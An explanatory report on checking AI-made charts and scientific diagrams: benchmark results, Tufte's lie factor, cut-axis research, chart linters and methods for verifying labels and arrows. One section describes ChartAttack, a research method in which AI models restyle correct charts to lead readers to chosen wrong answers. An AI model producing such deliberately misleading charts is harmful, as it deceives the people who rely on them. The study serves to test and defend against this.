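The comparison can miss errors too, because it first rescales each chart's values to run from 0 to 1, using that chart's minimum and maximum. The bakery's sales become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. If a system doubled every total by mistake, the resulting 200, 204, 208 and 220 would rescale to the same four numbers.

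| Benchmark | Starting point | Check on the numbers | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Text2Vis* | data and a question | automated scoring of the answer and chart | the step where a mistake began |
| *DV-World*, chart creation | a spreadsheet | cell-by-cell comparison with an expert's table | errors made before the data reached the spreadsheet |
| *VisCodeBench* | data files and a request | comparison of plotted values | errors in the files, or in the scale of all the values |
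| DEEPCHART | long documents | F1 for source and derived values | swapped labels |

Nguyen and colleagues tested a newer Claude model than Tang and colleagues did, Claude Opus 4.7, along with OpenAI's GPT-5. Each model worked through its maker's coding tool. Both produced a chart for nearly every task, and a judge model rated the charts above 4.5 out of 5 for readability. On charts from research papers, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest similarity to the reference data, at 0.81 out of 1. On charts from Our World in Data, a website about global issues, the best score was 0.69.

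Part of that gap may come from vague requests, because a system that chooses a different but reasonable set of years loses marks even if every number is true. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the human-written requests for charts from programming courses with more explicit ones written by a model, GPT-5's similarity score rose from 0.61 to 0.87. The more explicit requests brought little or no improvement on the other two sets of charts, so vagueness doesn't explain the whole gap. Data preparation also affected scores. On charts from research papers, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.86 when the data was ready to plot and 0.73 when it needed processing first.

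The most recent models still make many mistakes on related tasks. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) tested 20 model configurations available in September 2026 on professional spreadsheet tasks, which aren't specifically about charts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of its attempts, 28 points more than the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%. These scores suggest that newer models would do better on DEEPCHART than the ones Tang and colleagues tested, but the numbers still need to be checked.

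### Auditing a single chart

Someone can check a single chart without a benchmark by asking the maker for the data table, the code, and the exact place in the record each value came from. If the maker can supply only the image, the checker has to work from the values labelled on it. Using an AI model to read the image adds another source of error. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, warns that a model that invents values when reading charts can't certify a chart.

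The checker should then run the code and confirm that it produces the same chart. Searching the code can reveal typed-in numbers, filters that drop rows, and instructions that fill in missing values. Saving the plotted coordinates, as *VisCodeBench* does, lets the checker see whether the chart plots the values in the table.

The next job is to trace values to the record. For a small chart like the bakery's, the checker can trace all of them. For a large one, they should trace every value that a material claim depends on, plus a random sample of the rest. Small samples miss a lot. If 4 of a chart's 40 values are wrong, a random sample of 10 will miss all four about 30% of the time:

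(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.30

If about 14% of the values are wrong, a random sample of 20 will miss all the errors about 5% of the time. The checker should confirm each sampled value's quantity, unit, entity and period as well as the number. If a value is wrong, it makes sense to check everything that came from the same page or step, because one misread column can make many values wrong.

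Tracing values from the chart back to the record finds wrong values but can miss absent ones. If the bakery's data table lists monthly sales but stops at November, all eleven values will match the ledger. The checker therefore also needs to pick entries in the record and look for them in the table. Counting the months or comparing totals would also reveal the gap. The ledger's total for the year is £416,000 and the table's is £376,000, and the £40,000 difference is December's sales.

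The checker then recalculates the derived values from the record without reusing the maker's code, because copied code would repeat any mistakes in it. They should also check that the formula suits the request. A growth rate can compare a quarter with the previous one or with the same quarter a year earlier, and both calculations can be correct when only one is what was requested. The results should agree with the chart, its title and any text around it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvoCowork* that a spreadsheet and its summary can each look plausible and still give different totals.

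Asking another AI model to check the chart afterwards is a weak substitute for this work. Yue and colleagues tested this on 20 reports from a system that planned its charts before looking for data. The checking model could correct values but not look for new evidence or change a chart's design, and it raised the share of supported values from 11.1% to only 19.2%. When the researchers kept only charts in which every value had a source, the average number of charts per report fell from 6 to 1.45.

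When the data for a planned chart doesn't exist, the chart may need a different design. Yue and colleagues built a system that could change what a chart measured, or which places and years it covered, to fit the evidence the system found. Only 24.5% of the planned charts had enough evidence at the first attempt. Another 54.1% became possible after changes, and the system dropped the rest. In the finished charts, 82.7% of the values matched their cited source within the 10% tolerance.

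## Checking whether the drawing misleads

The bakery chart whose axis starts at 98 would pass every check on its numbers, so the checker also has to look at the impression its shapes give readers. When code draws a visual, much of the evidence is in the program, which sets where each axis starts, which way it runs and how the marks grow with the numbers.

### Six misleading designs

| Design | How it misleads | What to look for in the code |
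|---|---|---|
| Cut axis | The axis starts above zero, so small differences look large | The lower limit of the axis |
| Reversed axis | Larger values sit lower down, so a rise looks like a fall | Limits in the wrong order, or an instruction to invert the axis |
| Two scales | Each line has its own vertical axis, so the maker can stretch one until the two seem to match | A second vertical axis with different limits |
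| Area or 3D distortion | Areas grow faster than the values, or perspective enlarges whatever is in front | Icons that grow in both height and width, or a 3D chart type |
| Selected time range | The chart starts or stops at a date that hides an earlier rise or fall | Filters that drop dates |
| Unsuitable grouping | Unequal groups, such as ages 18–25 beside 26–60, make the wider group look more important | The boundaries of the groups or colour bands |

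Plotting software applies many of these settings automatically, so searching the code for suspicious instructions isn't enough. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* warns that automatic rescaling can make a chart misleading even when its labels are accurate. The checker should therefore run the program and read the limits from the finished chart.

Area errors are easy to make by accident. The SVG format sets the size of a circle by its radius, so a program that doubles the radius when the value doubles draws a circle with four times the area.

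The drawing code may not show that a chart covers only a selected part of the record. Suppose the bakery had sales of £130,000 in the quarter before the chart begins, so the steady growth is only a partial recovery. Someone may have removed that quarter before the AI system received the data, so the checker has to compare the chart's first and last dates with those in the record.

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 2,604 real charts, labelled for 12 misleading designs. The most common fault, in 33% of the charts, was a mismatch between the printed values and the sizes of the bars or slices. 3D effects appeared in 14% and truncated axes in 9%. Many of the charts came from websites that collect bad ones, so these figures don't show how common each fault is in everyday charts. A plotting program rarely draws a bar that doesn't match its label,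 because it computes the bar's length from the value, which an image model doesn't do.

### Tufte's lie factor

Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his books on charts, proposed a measure of visual exaggeration:

Lie factor = size of the effect shown ÷ size of the effect in the data

A lie factor of 1 means the picture is in proportion. A larger number means the picture exaggerates, and a number between 0 and 1 means it understates.

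Take two bars for values of 50 and 55 on an axis that starts at 45. The bars are 5 and 10 units high.

Effect shown = (10 − 5) ÷ 5 = 100%

Effect in the data = (55 − 50) ÷ 50 = 10%

Lie factor = 100% ÷ 10% = 10

For bars on a cut axis, there is a shortcut. Call the two values a and b and the start of the axis s. The effect shown is (b − a) ÷ (a − s) and the effect in the data is (b − a) ÷ a. Dividing the first by the second removes b:

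Lie factor = a ÷ (a − s)

The bakery's chart has a lie factor of 100 ÷ (100 − 98) = 50. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) reproduces a Fox News chart of a US tax rise in which the second bar is about six times as tall as the first. The bars show a 500% rise, but the tax rate rose by only 13%, so the lie factor is about 38.

A checker who has only an image can measure the bars in pixels. If bars labelled 50 and 55 are 200 and 260 pixels tall, the second bar is 30% taller but its value is only 10% larger, so the lie factor is 3.

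### Where the measure fails

The lie factor depends on the direction of the comparison. If the values fall from 55 to 50 on the same cut axis, the bars show a 50% drop when the real drop is 9.1%. The lie factor is then 5.5, compared with 10 for a rise from 50 to 55. For icons, it also depends on whether the checker measures height or area. An icon that doubles in height and width to show a doubled value has a lie factor of 1 by height and 3 by area.

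Percentage changes also need a meaningful zero. Warming from 10 °C to 11 °C is a 10% rise in Celsius but a 3.6% rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 51.8. The magazine *National Review* tweeted a temperature chart with an axis starting at 0 °F, which made the warming trend impossible to see. The chart still has a lie factor of exactly 1 when measured by height above the axis.

People often read a line chart by its slope, which depends on the chart's proportions. Doubling the chart's height doubles every slope but leaves the lie factor unchanged, because all the heights double together.

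The lie factor is not much use for checking charts with logarithmic scales, which suit comparisons of growth rates but are a poor choice for comparing amounts. On these scales, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. If the scale starts at 1, their heights are 1, 2 and 3 units, so the 900% rise from 10 to 100 looks like 100%, for a lie factor of 0.11. If the scale starts at 0.1, the same rise looks like 50% and the lie factor is 0.06.

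The measure also can't detect a misleading choice of time range or unevenly spaced dates, because the heights in such a chart may all be in proportion to the data. It works best for bars that should start at zero.

### When a cut axis is legitimate

Correll and colleagues reviewed a long-running argument about which charts should start at zero. Darrell Huff, in *How to Lie with Statistics*, wanted zero on every chart of positive amounts, because an axis that starts above zero can make a small rise look big without falsifying any number. The journalist Alberto Cairo applies the rule only to charts that show values by height or length. Cutting the bottom off a bar means its length is no longer proportional to its value, but a line shows values by position and angle. Tufte allows a chart of values over time to leave out zero. Chad Skelton, another journalist, thinks most line charts should include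 it, except where zero is arbitrary, as with temperature, or where including it would hide a small but important change.

Part of the disagreement is about whether people read lines differently from bars. Correll and colleagues showed 40 people bar and line charts with axes starting at 0, 25 or 50%. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0 raised the ratings by an average of 0.36 points, and there was no significant difference between bars and lines.

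Correll and colleagues then tried marking the cut with a visible break in the bars or a faded lower edge. Among 32 people, neither design clearly reduced the exaggeration, but the result was close to statistical significance (p = 0.05), so a small benefit remains possible. In a third experiment, 25 people had to estimate the bars' values before rating the change. A deeper cut didn't make their estimates of the change worse, but they still rated the change as larger, so viewers can read a chart's values correctly and still overrate the change.

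In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) analysed answers from 122 people about bar charts that compared monthly profits in two years. Cutting the axis made almost no difference when people compared the gaps between bars as amounts of money. When they compared percentage changes, a cut did clear harm only if it made smaller changes look larger than bigger ones.

Suppose a café's tea sales rise by 50%, from £40,000 to £60,000, and its coffee sales rise by 40%, from £30,000 to £42,000.

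| Axis starts at | Growth in the tea bars | Growth in the coffee bars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 67% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 120% |

The order flips once the axis starts above 15. In Long and Kay's experiment, cutting the axis this way lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 12.5 percentage points. Their participants had practised with feedback, so casual readers might do worse. Long and Kay accept a cut axis when the designer knows readers will compare gaps, but advise against one in a static chart that people may use in unpredictable ways.

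*A Lie Reveals the Truth* (Ritchie, Wigdor and Chevalier, 2019) proposes that interactive charts show a view with a cut axis only temporarily, so that readers can examine a small difference without losing sight of the full scale.

A sensible rule for static charts is to start bars at zero and to choose a line chart's range by the size of change that matters. A rise in a patient's temperature from 37 to 39.5 °C is a serious fever, but it looks almost flat on an axis that starts at zero. A range of 35 to 42 °C would show it properly. The checker should write the smallest important change on the claim list before seeing the chart, because the chart's range will influence what looks important.

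### How far people misread distorted charts

*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found across five studies that 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was cut. The effect persisted after the researchers taught people about it, and PhD students in quantitative fields were susceptible too. Noticing the cut may not help much either, since many of the young adults in *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* mentioned that an axis didn't start at zero but drew no conclusion from it. None of them initially described the 3D effect in a pie chart as misleading.

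Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 247 people in the United States a story about an invented bird in Denmark, with a line chart showing its population growing. The chart's axis started at zero for some people and was truncated for others, who overestimated the percentage increase by about 9 points more. Driessen and colleagues report that this effect disappeared when they accounted for people's skill at reading graphs.

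That conclusion depends on how one reads their statistical model, in which the effect of the cut axis is 5.68 points plus 1.96 points for each point on a four-point skill test. Driessen and colleagues call the 5.68 non-significant, but it is the effect only for someone who scored zero. For someone with the average score of about 1.7, the effect is 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.7, or about 9 points. The cut axis therefore seems to have distorted people's estimates after all. It had much less influence on their opinions of the trend, which it moved by about 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Changing the story from an invasive bird to an endangered one moved them by 1.86.

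*Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 misleading designs using answers from 68 students, each of whom saw 56 misleading charts and 56 normal charts of the same data. The table gives the odds of a correct answer with the normal chart divided by the odds with the misleading one.

| Design | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Line chart with unevenly spaced dates | 15.4 |
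| Line chart with a reversed vertical axis | 7.1 |
| Line chart with two vertical axes | 6.3 |
| 3D pie chart | 4.2 |
| Scatter plot with a logarithmic axis | 2.9 |
| 3D bar chart | 1.8 |
| Line chart with a cut axis | 1.5 |
| Bar chart with a cut axis | 1.4 |

If 80% of people answer correctly with a normal chart, an odds ratio of 15.4 means that about 21% answer correctly with the misleading one, and a ratio of 1.4 means that about 74% do.

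The cut axis, which gets most of the attention, ranks near the bottom, perhaps partly because of the scoring. Students typed in an estimate for cut axes, and Rho and colleagues accepted a range of answers that could include a mild exaggeration. For reversed axes and uneven dates, students chose from a list. The exact ranking is therefore uncertain, but a checker who looks only for cut axes will miss designs that can make people get a trend completely wrong.

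### What ChartAttack found

*ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can produce deliberately misleading charts. The system starts with a correct bar or line chart, a question about it and the right answer. A model chooses among known misleading designs, such as a reversed axis or a 3D effect, and changes the chart's formatting without changing the data. It also records the wrong answer that the new chart should lead to.

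The researchers tested 19 AI models on the original and altered charts. Altering the charts lowered accuracy by an average of 17.2 percentage points on the collection that supplied the system's examples, and by 11.9 points on two other collections. In the first collection, 11.2% of answers changed from the correct one to the wrong answer the system had predicted.

Stacking bars lowered accuracy the most there, by 41.5 points, followed by 3D effects at 30.6. In the other collections, 3D effects lowered accuracy by 55 and 61 points, but only 4 to 5% of answers changed from the correct one to the predicted wrong one. The 3D effect apparently made those charts hard to read without leading readers to a particular false belief.

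People also did worse with misleading charts. In an experiment with 48 participants, two groups did about equally well on questions about correct charts. One group then saw more correct charts and got 88.3% of the answers right, while the other saw misleading charts and got 71.9% right.

These drops probably overstate the harm to an average chart, because Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues built their test set from charts and questions on which misleading designs had already fooled a majority of three older models. But when they applied suitable designs at random, one model's accuracy still fell by 22.7 points, compared with 25.3 when the attacking model chose them, so a careless design might do almost as much harm as a deliberate one.

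Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues conclude that "data faithfulness alone is insufficient". The table behind each altered chart is still correct, so a checker who compared only the tables with the record would pass every chart. Telling the attacking models not to distort charts did not change the success rate in any of the three set-ups the researchers tried.

### Misleading designs that nobody requested

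There is less evidence about how often AI systems make misleading charts for ordinary requests. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) examined charts of official statistics and found recurring faults in first attempts. Models often treated dates as plain text, which put them in the wrong order or spaced them unevenly. Some models drew lines where bars would have been better, or left missing values and outliers untreated, which produced jagged or misleading trends.

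The date problem is worrying because uneven dates had the highest odds ratio in Rho and colleagues' experiment. If a table has figures for 2015, 2020, 2021 and 2022, a program that treats the years as text spaces them equally, so a change over five years looks as sudden as a change over one. The checker can catch this by confirming that the program has converted the column to dates or numbers.

Human-made charts provide a rough baseline. Zhuang, Huang and Acuna (2021) estimated in *Graphical integrity issues in open access publications* that about 5% of bar charts in biomedical papers have a cut or broken vertical axis. To get a comparable figure for an AI system, a researcher could give it a few hundred ordinary requests, keep the first chart from each, and count the misleading designs. The requests shouldn't mention axes or honesty, since either could change how the system draws.

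### Rule-based chart checkers

Programmers use tools called linters to scan code for common mistakes, and researchers have built similar tools for charts. *VizLinter* (2021) checks a chart's specification (the text that defines its data, marks and axes) against 41 rules. It reports any rule the chart breaks and can suggest a fix.

*MisVisFix* (2025) notes that such tools are limited because they need the code behind a chart and check the chart's structure without considering its context. The need for code is a serious obstacle with pictures from the web, but much less of one with visuals that AI systems draw with code, since the maker can supply the program.

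Tonglet and colleagues measured how much the code matters. Their linter reads the labels and positions of the marks along each axis. It reports a cut axis if a vertical axis starts above zero, two scales if the vertical axes have different labels, and uneven intervals if the spacing isn't constant. With exact axis data from charts the researchers had generated, 99.7% of its warnings were correct, and it caught 52.2% of the misleading charts. It missed many of the others because it covers only 6 of the 12 designs. When another program had to read the axes from images of real charts, 63.1% of the warnings were correct and the linter caught 20.4% of the misleading charts.

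Zhuang and colleagues trained a detector to find cut axes in images of bar charts from scientific papers. About 77% of its warnings were right, but it found only 37% of the faulty charts. One cause was poor text recognition, because the detector couldn't check an axis whose numbers it had misread. A general AI model could inspect the image instead, but Seto and colleagues found that recent models struggle with this when they aren't told what to look for.

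Even with perfect axis data, a linter's rules don't account for a chart's purpose. Tonglet and colleagues' rule for cut axes would flag the patient's temperature chart, which has good reason to start at 35 °C, but would pass the *National Review* chart because its axis starts at zero. No rule about axes can detect that the bakery's chart leaves out an earlier quarter or that its title overstates the data.

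The checker should therefore treat a warning as a reason to look more closely. They can redraw the chart from the same data with a plain design, such as bars that start at zero, evenly spaced dates and the full time range. They can then show each version to a different group of people and ask both groups about the material claims. If people who see the bakery's original chart say that sales multiplied, and people who see the redrawn one say that sales rose by about a tenth, the original design has failed.

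## Checking diagrams and infographics made by image models

When an image model draws a heat pump, the checker has only the finished picture, the record and the claim list, with no program to run or data table to open. *SciDiagBench* (2026) notes that generated diagrams can look plausible while showing incomplete or incorrect scientific relations, so a quick look isn't enough.

Software can help check a picture by reading back its text, answering yes/no questions about it, or converting it into a list of boxes and arrows to compare with a reference.

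### Reading the text back

The checker lists the labels the picture must contain, such as "compressor" and "55 °C". Text-recognition software then lists the words in the picture, and a program matches the two lists. The software often misreads a letter, so the program may accept near matches. It measures how near they are by edit distance, the number of characters it must insert, delete or replace to turn one label into the other.

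Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, divides the edit distance by the label's length and accepts anything below 0.30. The text score then combines two quantities:

Text score = 0.7 × share of required labels found + 0.3 × (1 − average character error rate of the labels found)

That tolerance is too loose for numbers and scientific names. "65 °C" differs from "55 °C" in one character out of five, a distance of 0.2, so the program would accept one for the other. One of Chen's tasks is a cell-signalling diagram that includes PIP2 and PIP3, two different molecules. Suppose a diagram needs nine labels, including these two, and the image model's only mistake is to write PIP2 for both. Their distance is 0.25, so all nine labels count as found. The average error rate is 0.25 ÷ 9 = 0.028, and the text score is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.972 = 0.99. A checker should require exact matches for numbers, units,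 formulas and names that differ by one character.

Image models can produce neatly lettered text that has the wrong words. *TextCanvasBench* (Zhaoqianqian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the shapes of the letters separately from the accuracy of the text, so a well-formed wrong word does well on the first measure and badly on the second. The accuracy score also deducts marks for extra and repeated text, which a search for required labels would miss. Five image models produced similarly good travel illustrations from a short request. When asked for a guide with four destinations and several blocks of text, the open-source models dropped and garbled more of the text than the commercial ones did. A test should therefore use as much text as the real picture will contain.

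A correctly spelt label can also be on the wrong part. If the image model swaps "compressor" and "condenser", a program that only checks whether the words appear will pass the diagram. The checker can catch the swap by confirming that each label is on the right part or by asking a question about the part the label names.

The text reader makes mistakes of its own. *LayerCanvas* (Gupta, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tested Tesseract, a common text-recognition program, on infographics drawn with code, in which every label was correct. Tesseract found 96.4% of the words somewhere in the image, but only 67.6% of the labels matched exactly when checked in their proper places, so nearly a third of the correct labels would have failed a strict test. The images were only 768 by 512 pixels, and larger ones might be easier to read.

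To measure this error, the checker can draw a control picture with code, using the same labels at the same size, and run the same reader on it. A person should then look at every apparent mistake in the real picture. Using an AI model as the reader, as Chen did, may instead miss real mistakes. For example, the model may read a misspelt "condensor" as the familiar word "condenser".

### Asking yes/no questions

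A question can test more than spelling. For example, the claim "Refrigerant flows from the compressor to the condenser" becomes the question "Is there an arrow between the compressor and the condenser, with its head at the condenser?" Each question, like the claim it comes from, must make sense on its own.

*IGenBench*, published in January 2026, applies this method to infographics. It collected about 42,000 infographics from the web and selected 600, covering 30 types. An AI model described each one's layout and extracted its data, and people corrected the results. The description and data formed the prompt for the image model.

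A language model then turned each sentence of the layout description into a question, such as whether a particular title appears at the top left. Visualisation experts contributed general requirements that every data item should appear, the order should be right, and sizes should be in proportion to the values. The model adapted these requirements to each chart. This produced 5,259 questions, or about nine per infographic.

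The judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives each answer a 1 or a 0. It may give a 1 only if the picture clearly meets the requirement, so anything ambiguous, partly right or unreadable gets a 0. This is a sensible rule for a picture meant to inform people, since an unreadable number is little use to them. But it gives the same 0 whether the picture is wrong or the judge is uncertain. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues instead keep "unknown" as a separate answer and report a range. If a picture passes seven questions, fails two and leaves one unresolved, they score it between 0.7 and 0.8, while the *IGenBench* rule would give it 0.7.

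| Image model | Questions passed | Infographics that passed every question |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 90% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 61% | 6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 55% | 12% |
| Average of all ten models | 39% | 7% |

Much of the drop from 90% to 49% comes from requiring an infographic to pass every question. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of nine questions and its mistakes were independent, it would pass all nine 0.9⁹ = 39% of the time. Nano Banana Pro's rate was higher because its mistakes tended to fall in the same pictures. Adding more questions would lower the rate further, so the share of perfect infographics is comparable only between models tested on the same questions.

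Questions about whether all the data appeared were the hardest, with an average pass rate of 21%. When a request listed 15 websites to show as circles, even Nano Banana Pro drew 16.

The test can also miss wrong numbers. The instructions for writing the expert-based questions forbid a separate question for each row of data, and one of those questions asks only whether the printed numbers are consistent with each other. An infographic could misprint one value out of 15 and still pass. Someone checking a single infographic can avoid this by writing a question for every material value on the claim list.

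A judge model may also answer from what it learned about the subject in training instead of from the picture. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of software diagrams that differed only in the direction of an arrow. One diagram might show a dog as a kind of animal, and the other an animal as a kind of dog. Average accuracy fell from 74% to 46% when the arrow contradicted common knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 91% on both versions, but fell to 86% when the researchers added a third box and a second reversed arrow.

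A judge could pass a heat pump diagram with a reversed arrow by relying on prior knowledge of which way refrigerant flows instead of the image. The question "Which part does the arrowhead touch?" reveals less about the expected answer than "Does refrigerant flow from the compressor to the condenser?" The checker can also ask about both directions, since a judge that answers yes to both is probably not reading the arrow.

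### Law, structure and process

*SciIR* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides the content of scientific pictures into three categories. Structure covers the parts and their arrangement, process covers what happens and what causes it, and law covers the rules the picture must obey, such as how many bonds an atom can form.

In the heat pump, the condenser's position between the compressor and the expansion valve is structure. The refrigerant's change from gas to liquid as it gives up heat is process. If the picture shows 3 kW of heat entering from the outdoor air and 1 kW of electricity, conservation of energy requires 4 kW to come out, ignoring losses. A picture with 6 kW going into the room breaks this law even if every part and arrow is in the right place. Comparing labels or arrows one at a time would not reveal the error, so the checker also needs a question about whether the numbers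 are consistent with each other.

Ma and colleagues based 800 requests on figures from *Nature* and *Nature Communications*, each involving at least two of the categories. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a question for every scientific term, plus questions meant to catch invented details such as chemical bonds that don't exist. The model acting as judge had to find and describe the relevant part of the picture before answering. A picture that failed one question failed the whole category. They scored text separately, so a spelling mistake didn't count as a scientific one.

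| Image model | Structure | Process | Law | Text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 95% | 97% | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 76% | 72% | 62% | 41% | 62% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 63% | 60% | 49% | 47% | 55% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 50% | 37% | 40% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 with extra training | 59% | 53% | 43% | 15% | 43% |

The extra training, which used scientific figures with written explanations of their logic, raised the process score by 16 points but the law score by only 3. The text score didn't change.

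Nano Banana Pro's near-perfect result calls for some caution because Google makes both it and the model that wrote the questions, although *IGenBench* found no sign that its Google judge favoured Google's image models. Ma and colleagues' questions also rely on a description that an AI model extracted from the original figure, so a correct picture could fail if that model misread the figure.

### Turning the picture back into boxes and arrows

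Asking questions about a diagram checks only the connections somebody thought to ask about, but for flowcharts and similar diagrams, software can try to recover every connection. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SciFlow-Bench*, call this a round trip because a description becomes a picture, which becomes structured data again.

Their benchmark, released in February 2026, uses 500 figures from computing papers published in 2025. The image model receives a description of the paper's method and draws a diagram. A parser made of several programs then finds the boxes and reads their labels. An AI model identifies the connections and writes them in Mermaid, a text language for diagrams in which "compressor --> condenser" stands for an arrow. Another program pairs the boxes with those in the reference diagram by the meaning of their labels, so that "expansion valve" could match "throttle valve",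 and then compares the arrows. The structure score is a weighted average of the F1 scores for boxes (40%) and arrows (60%).

Suppose that the reference diagram of the heat pump has six arrows. The generated one also has six, but only four are right.

| Reference | Generated diagram | Result |
|---|---|---|
| condenser → expansion valve | condenser → expansion valve | right |
| expansion valve → evaporator | expansion valve → evaporator | right |
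| evaporator → compressor | evaporator → compressor | right |
| outdoor air → evaporator | outdoor air → evaporator | right |
| compressor → condenser | condenser → compressor | reversed |
| condenser → room | none | missing |
| none | room → outdoor air | invented |

Four of the six arrows in the generated diagram match four of the six in the reference. Precision and recall are therefore both 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67, and so is F1.

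### Why a reversed arrow can matter more than its score

The invented arrow and the reversed arrow count equally against precision, although the reversed arrow is the more serious mistake. The invented arrow shows heat leaking out of the house, which the manual doesn't cover, but this does little harm to an explanation of the heat pump. With the reversed arrow, refrigerant enters the compressor from both sides and never leaves, so the diagram shows a machine that can't work.

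Leaving out the reversed arrow would raise precision to 4 ÷ 5 and leave recall unchanged, so F1 would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73. But a viewer may notice a gap and look for the missing connection, whereas a reversed arrow shows them the wrong direction.

One wrong arrow can also affect many conclusions. If six arrows join seven steps in a line, a viewer can trace 21 routes from an earlier step to a later one. Reversing the third arrow breaks all 12 routes (3 × 4) from the first three steps to the last four, so one error in six arrows breaks more than half of the routes.

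Some scoring rules are even more lenient. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of science illustrations, splits the marks for each relation equally between its type and its direction. A reversed arrow can therefore earn half marks if the judge decides the relation is present.

Zhang and colleagues accept arrows that skip a step, so if the reference shows A leading to B and B to C, an arrow from A to C counts as correct. This works for a straight sequence but fails for a loop. In the reference diagram, refrigerant flows from the condenser through the valve and evaporator to the compressor, so the reversed arrow from condenser to compressor would count as correct.

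A better approach is to report reversed arrows separately and mark the ones that matter. *Sivia* (2026) labels each required relation correct, omitted, ambiguous or incorrect, which at least separates wrong arrows from missing ones. *Back2Struct* (2026) scores diagrams from 0 to 5 by whether mistakes change their logic. A diagram with one or two minor mismatches still gets a 4, but one whose core logic is unclear or largely wrong gets a 1 or 2. The heat pump diagram could score that low despite its four correct arrows.

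The meaning of an arrow matters as well as its direction. *Sivia* gives the example of building code from a plan and checking code against that plan, which are different relations between the same two things. A parser that records only the two ends of an arrow can't distinguish these relations.

### When the parser is at fault

Suppose an image model draws all six heat pump arrows correctly, but the parser misses one and reads another backwards. The parser then lists five arrows, four of them correct, so precision is 4 ÷ 5, recall is 4 ÷ 6 and F1 is 0.73. The correct diagram therefore scores little better than the faulty one in the table.

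This is a realistic amount of error. When Zhang and colleagues had people correct the parser's output for 100 published figures, its F1 was 0.91 for boxes but only 0.71 for arrows. For 30 pictures by Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image), the arrow score was 0.70. Because the score was about the same for figures that people had drawn, flaws peculiar to generated pictures can't be the main cause of the remaining errors, which Zhang and colleagues mainly blame on unclear generated pictures. The same parser also produced the 500 references, so its mistakes can affect both sides of the comparison.

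*SciFigBench* (2026) compared automatic readings of 4,352 method figures with versions that people had checked, and found a similar pattern. Text was fairly reliable, but structure was much harder to recover. The overall F1 was 82%.

Errors in reading text also lead to errors in identifying boxes and arrows. When Zhang and colleagues switched off their text reader, the share of boxes the parser recovered fell from 96% to 48%, because it couldn't identify boxes without labels. F1 for arrows fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

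Rules for missing boxes can also hide mistakes. *Text2Arch* (2026) counts arrows only between boxes that appear in both diagrams. If an image model left out the condenser and its three arrows but drew the other three arrows correctly, precision and recall for arrows would both be 1. The score for boxes would show that the condenser was missing, so the checker needs to report scores for both boxes and arrows.

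The tolerance for matching labels can change the result too. *ChartArena* (2026) defines three levels of strictness, requiring a similarity of 1.00, 0.85 or 0.60. A large difference between the strict and lenient scores suggests that many of the failures are due to wording.

But parser errors probably don't explain the very low scores in *SciFlow-Bench*. Nano Banana Pro had the best structure score, 0.116 out of 1. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had an older model, GPT-4o, write drawing code for the same diagrams. The parser had an F1 score of 0.89 for reading arrows in such clean drawings, yet GPT-4o's drawings had a structure score of only 0.091.

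A more likely cause is the choice of reference. Two people could draw different but faithful diagrams from the same description, but the benchmark compares each picture with the paper's own figure. A faithful picture may therefore score low because it differs from that figure. Chen avoids this by listing what any correct figure must contain, with no reference image. A checker who uses the round-trip method should likewise take the expected arrows from the claim list and allow for acceptable alternatives.

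For a single diagram, the parser is most useful for showing a person where to look. The person can trace each arrow it reports as missing, reversed or invented, and also check the arrows behind important claims in case the parser missed a mistake.

### Errors in scientific figures

Chen's SciDraw-Bench, from June 2026, has 32 tasks covering eight types of figure, including mechanism diagrams, flowcharts and drawings of apparatus. Each task lists the labels, relations and parts the figure needs, the field's drawing conventions, and things that must not appear. Chen sorts failures into five types.

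| Error | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled text | "MOTOR" where the label should be "mTOR" | Text read-back |
| Off-task rendering | Abstract decoration with no diagram in it | A quick look |
| Hallucinated entity | A molecule that the request doesn't include | An inventory of the picture |
| Relation inversion | A protein that blocks another molecule appears to activate it | Questions about each relation |
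| Convention violation | A cell membrane drawn as one layer instead of two | Questions written by someone in the field |

Relation inversion includes arrows drawn with the wrong type of head, as well as reversed arrows. Biologists draw activation with a pointed arrow and inhibition with a blunt one, and both can run in the same direction between the same two molecules. A parser has to record the shape of the arrow's end to detect this mistake.

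Chen has so far tested only three systems on eight tasks, with two pictures per task. A specialist product, SciDraw AI, scored 0.91, ahead of Qwen-Image at 0.64 and Ideogram v3 at 0.57. This is weak evidence for a ranking. The winning product shares its name with the benchmark, and Chen has not yet compared the scores with human ratings and did not include the strongest commercial image models.

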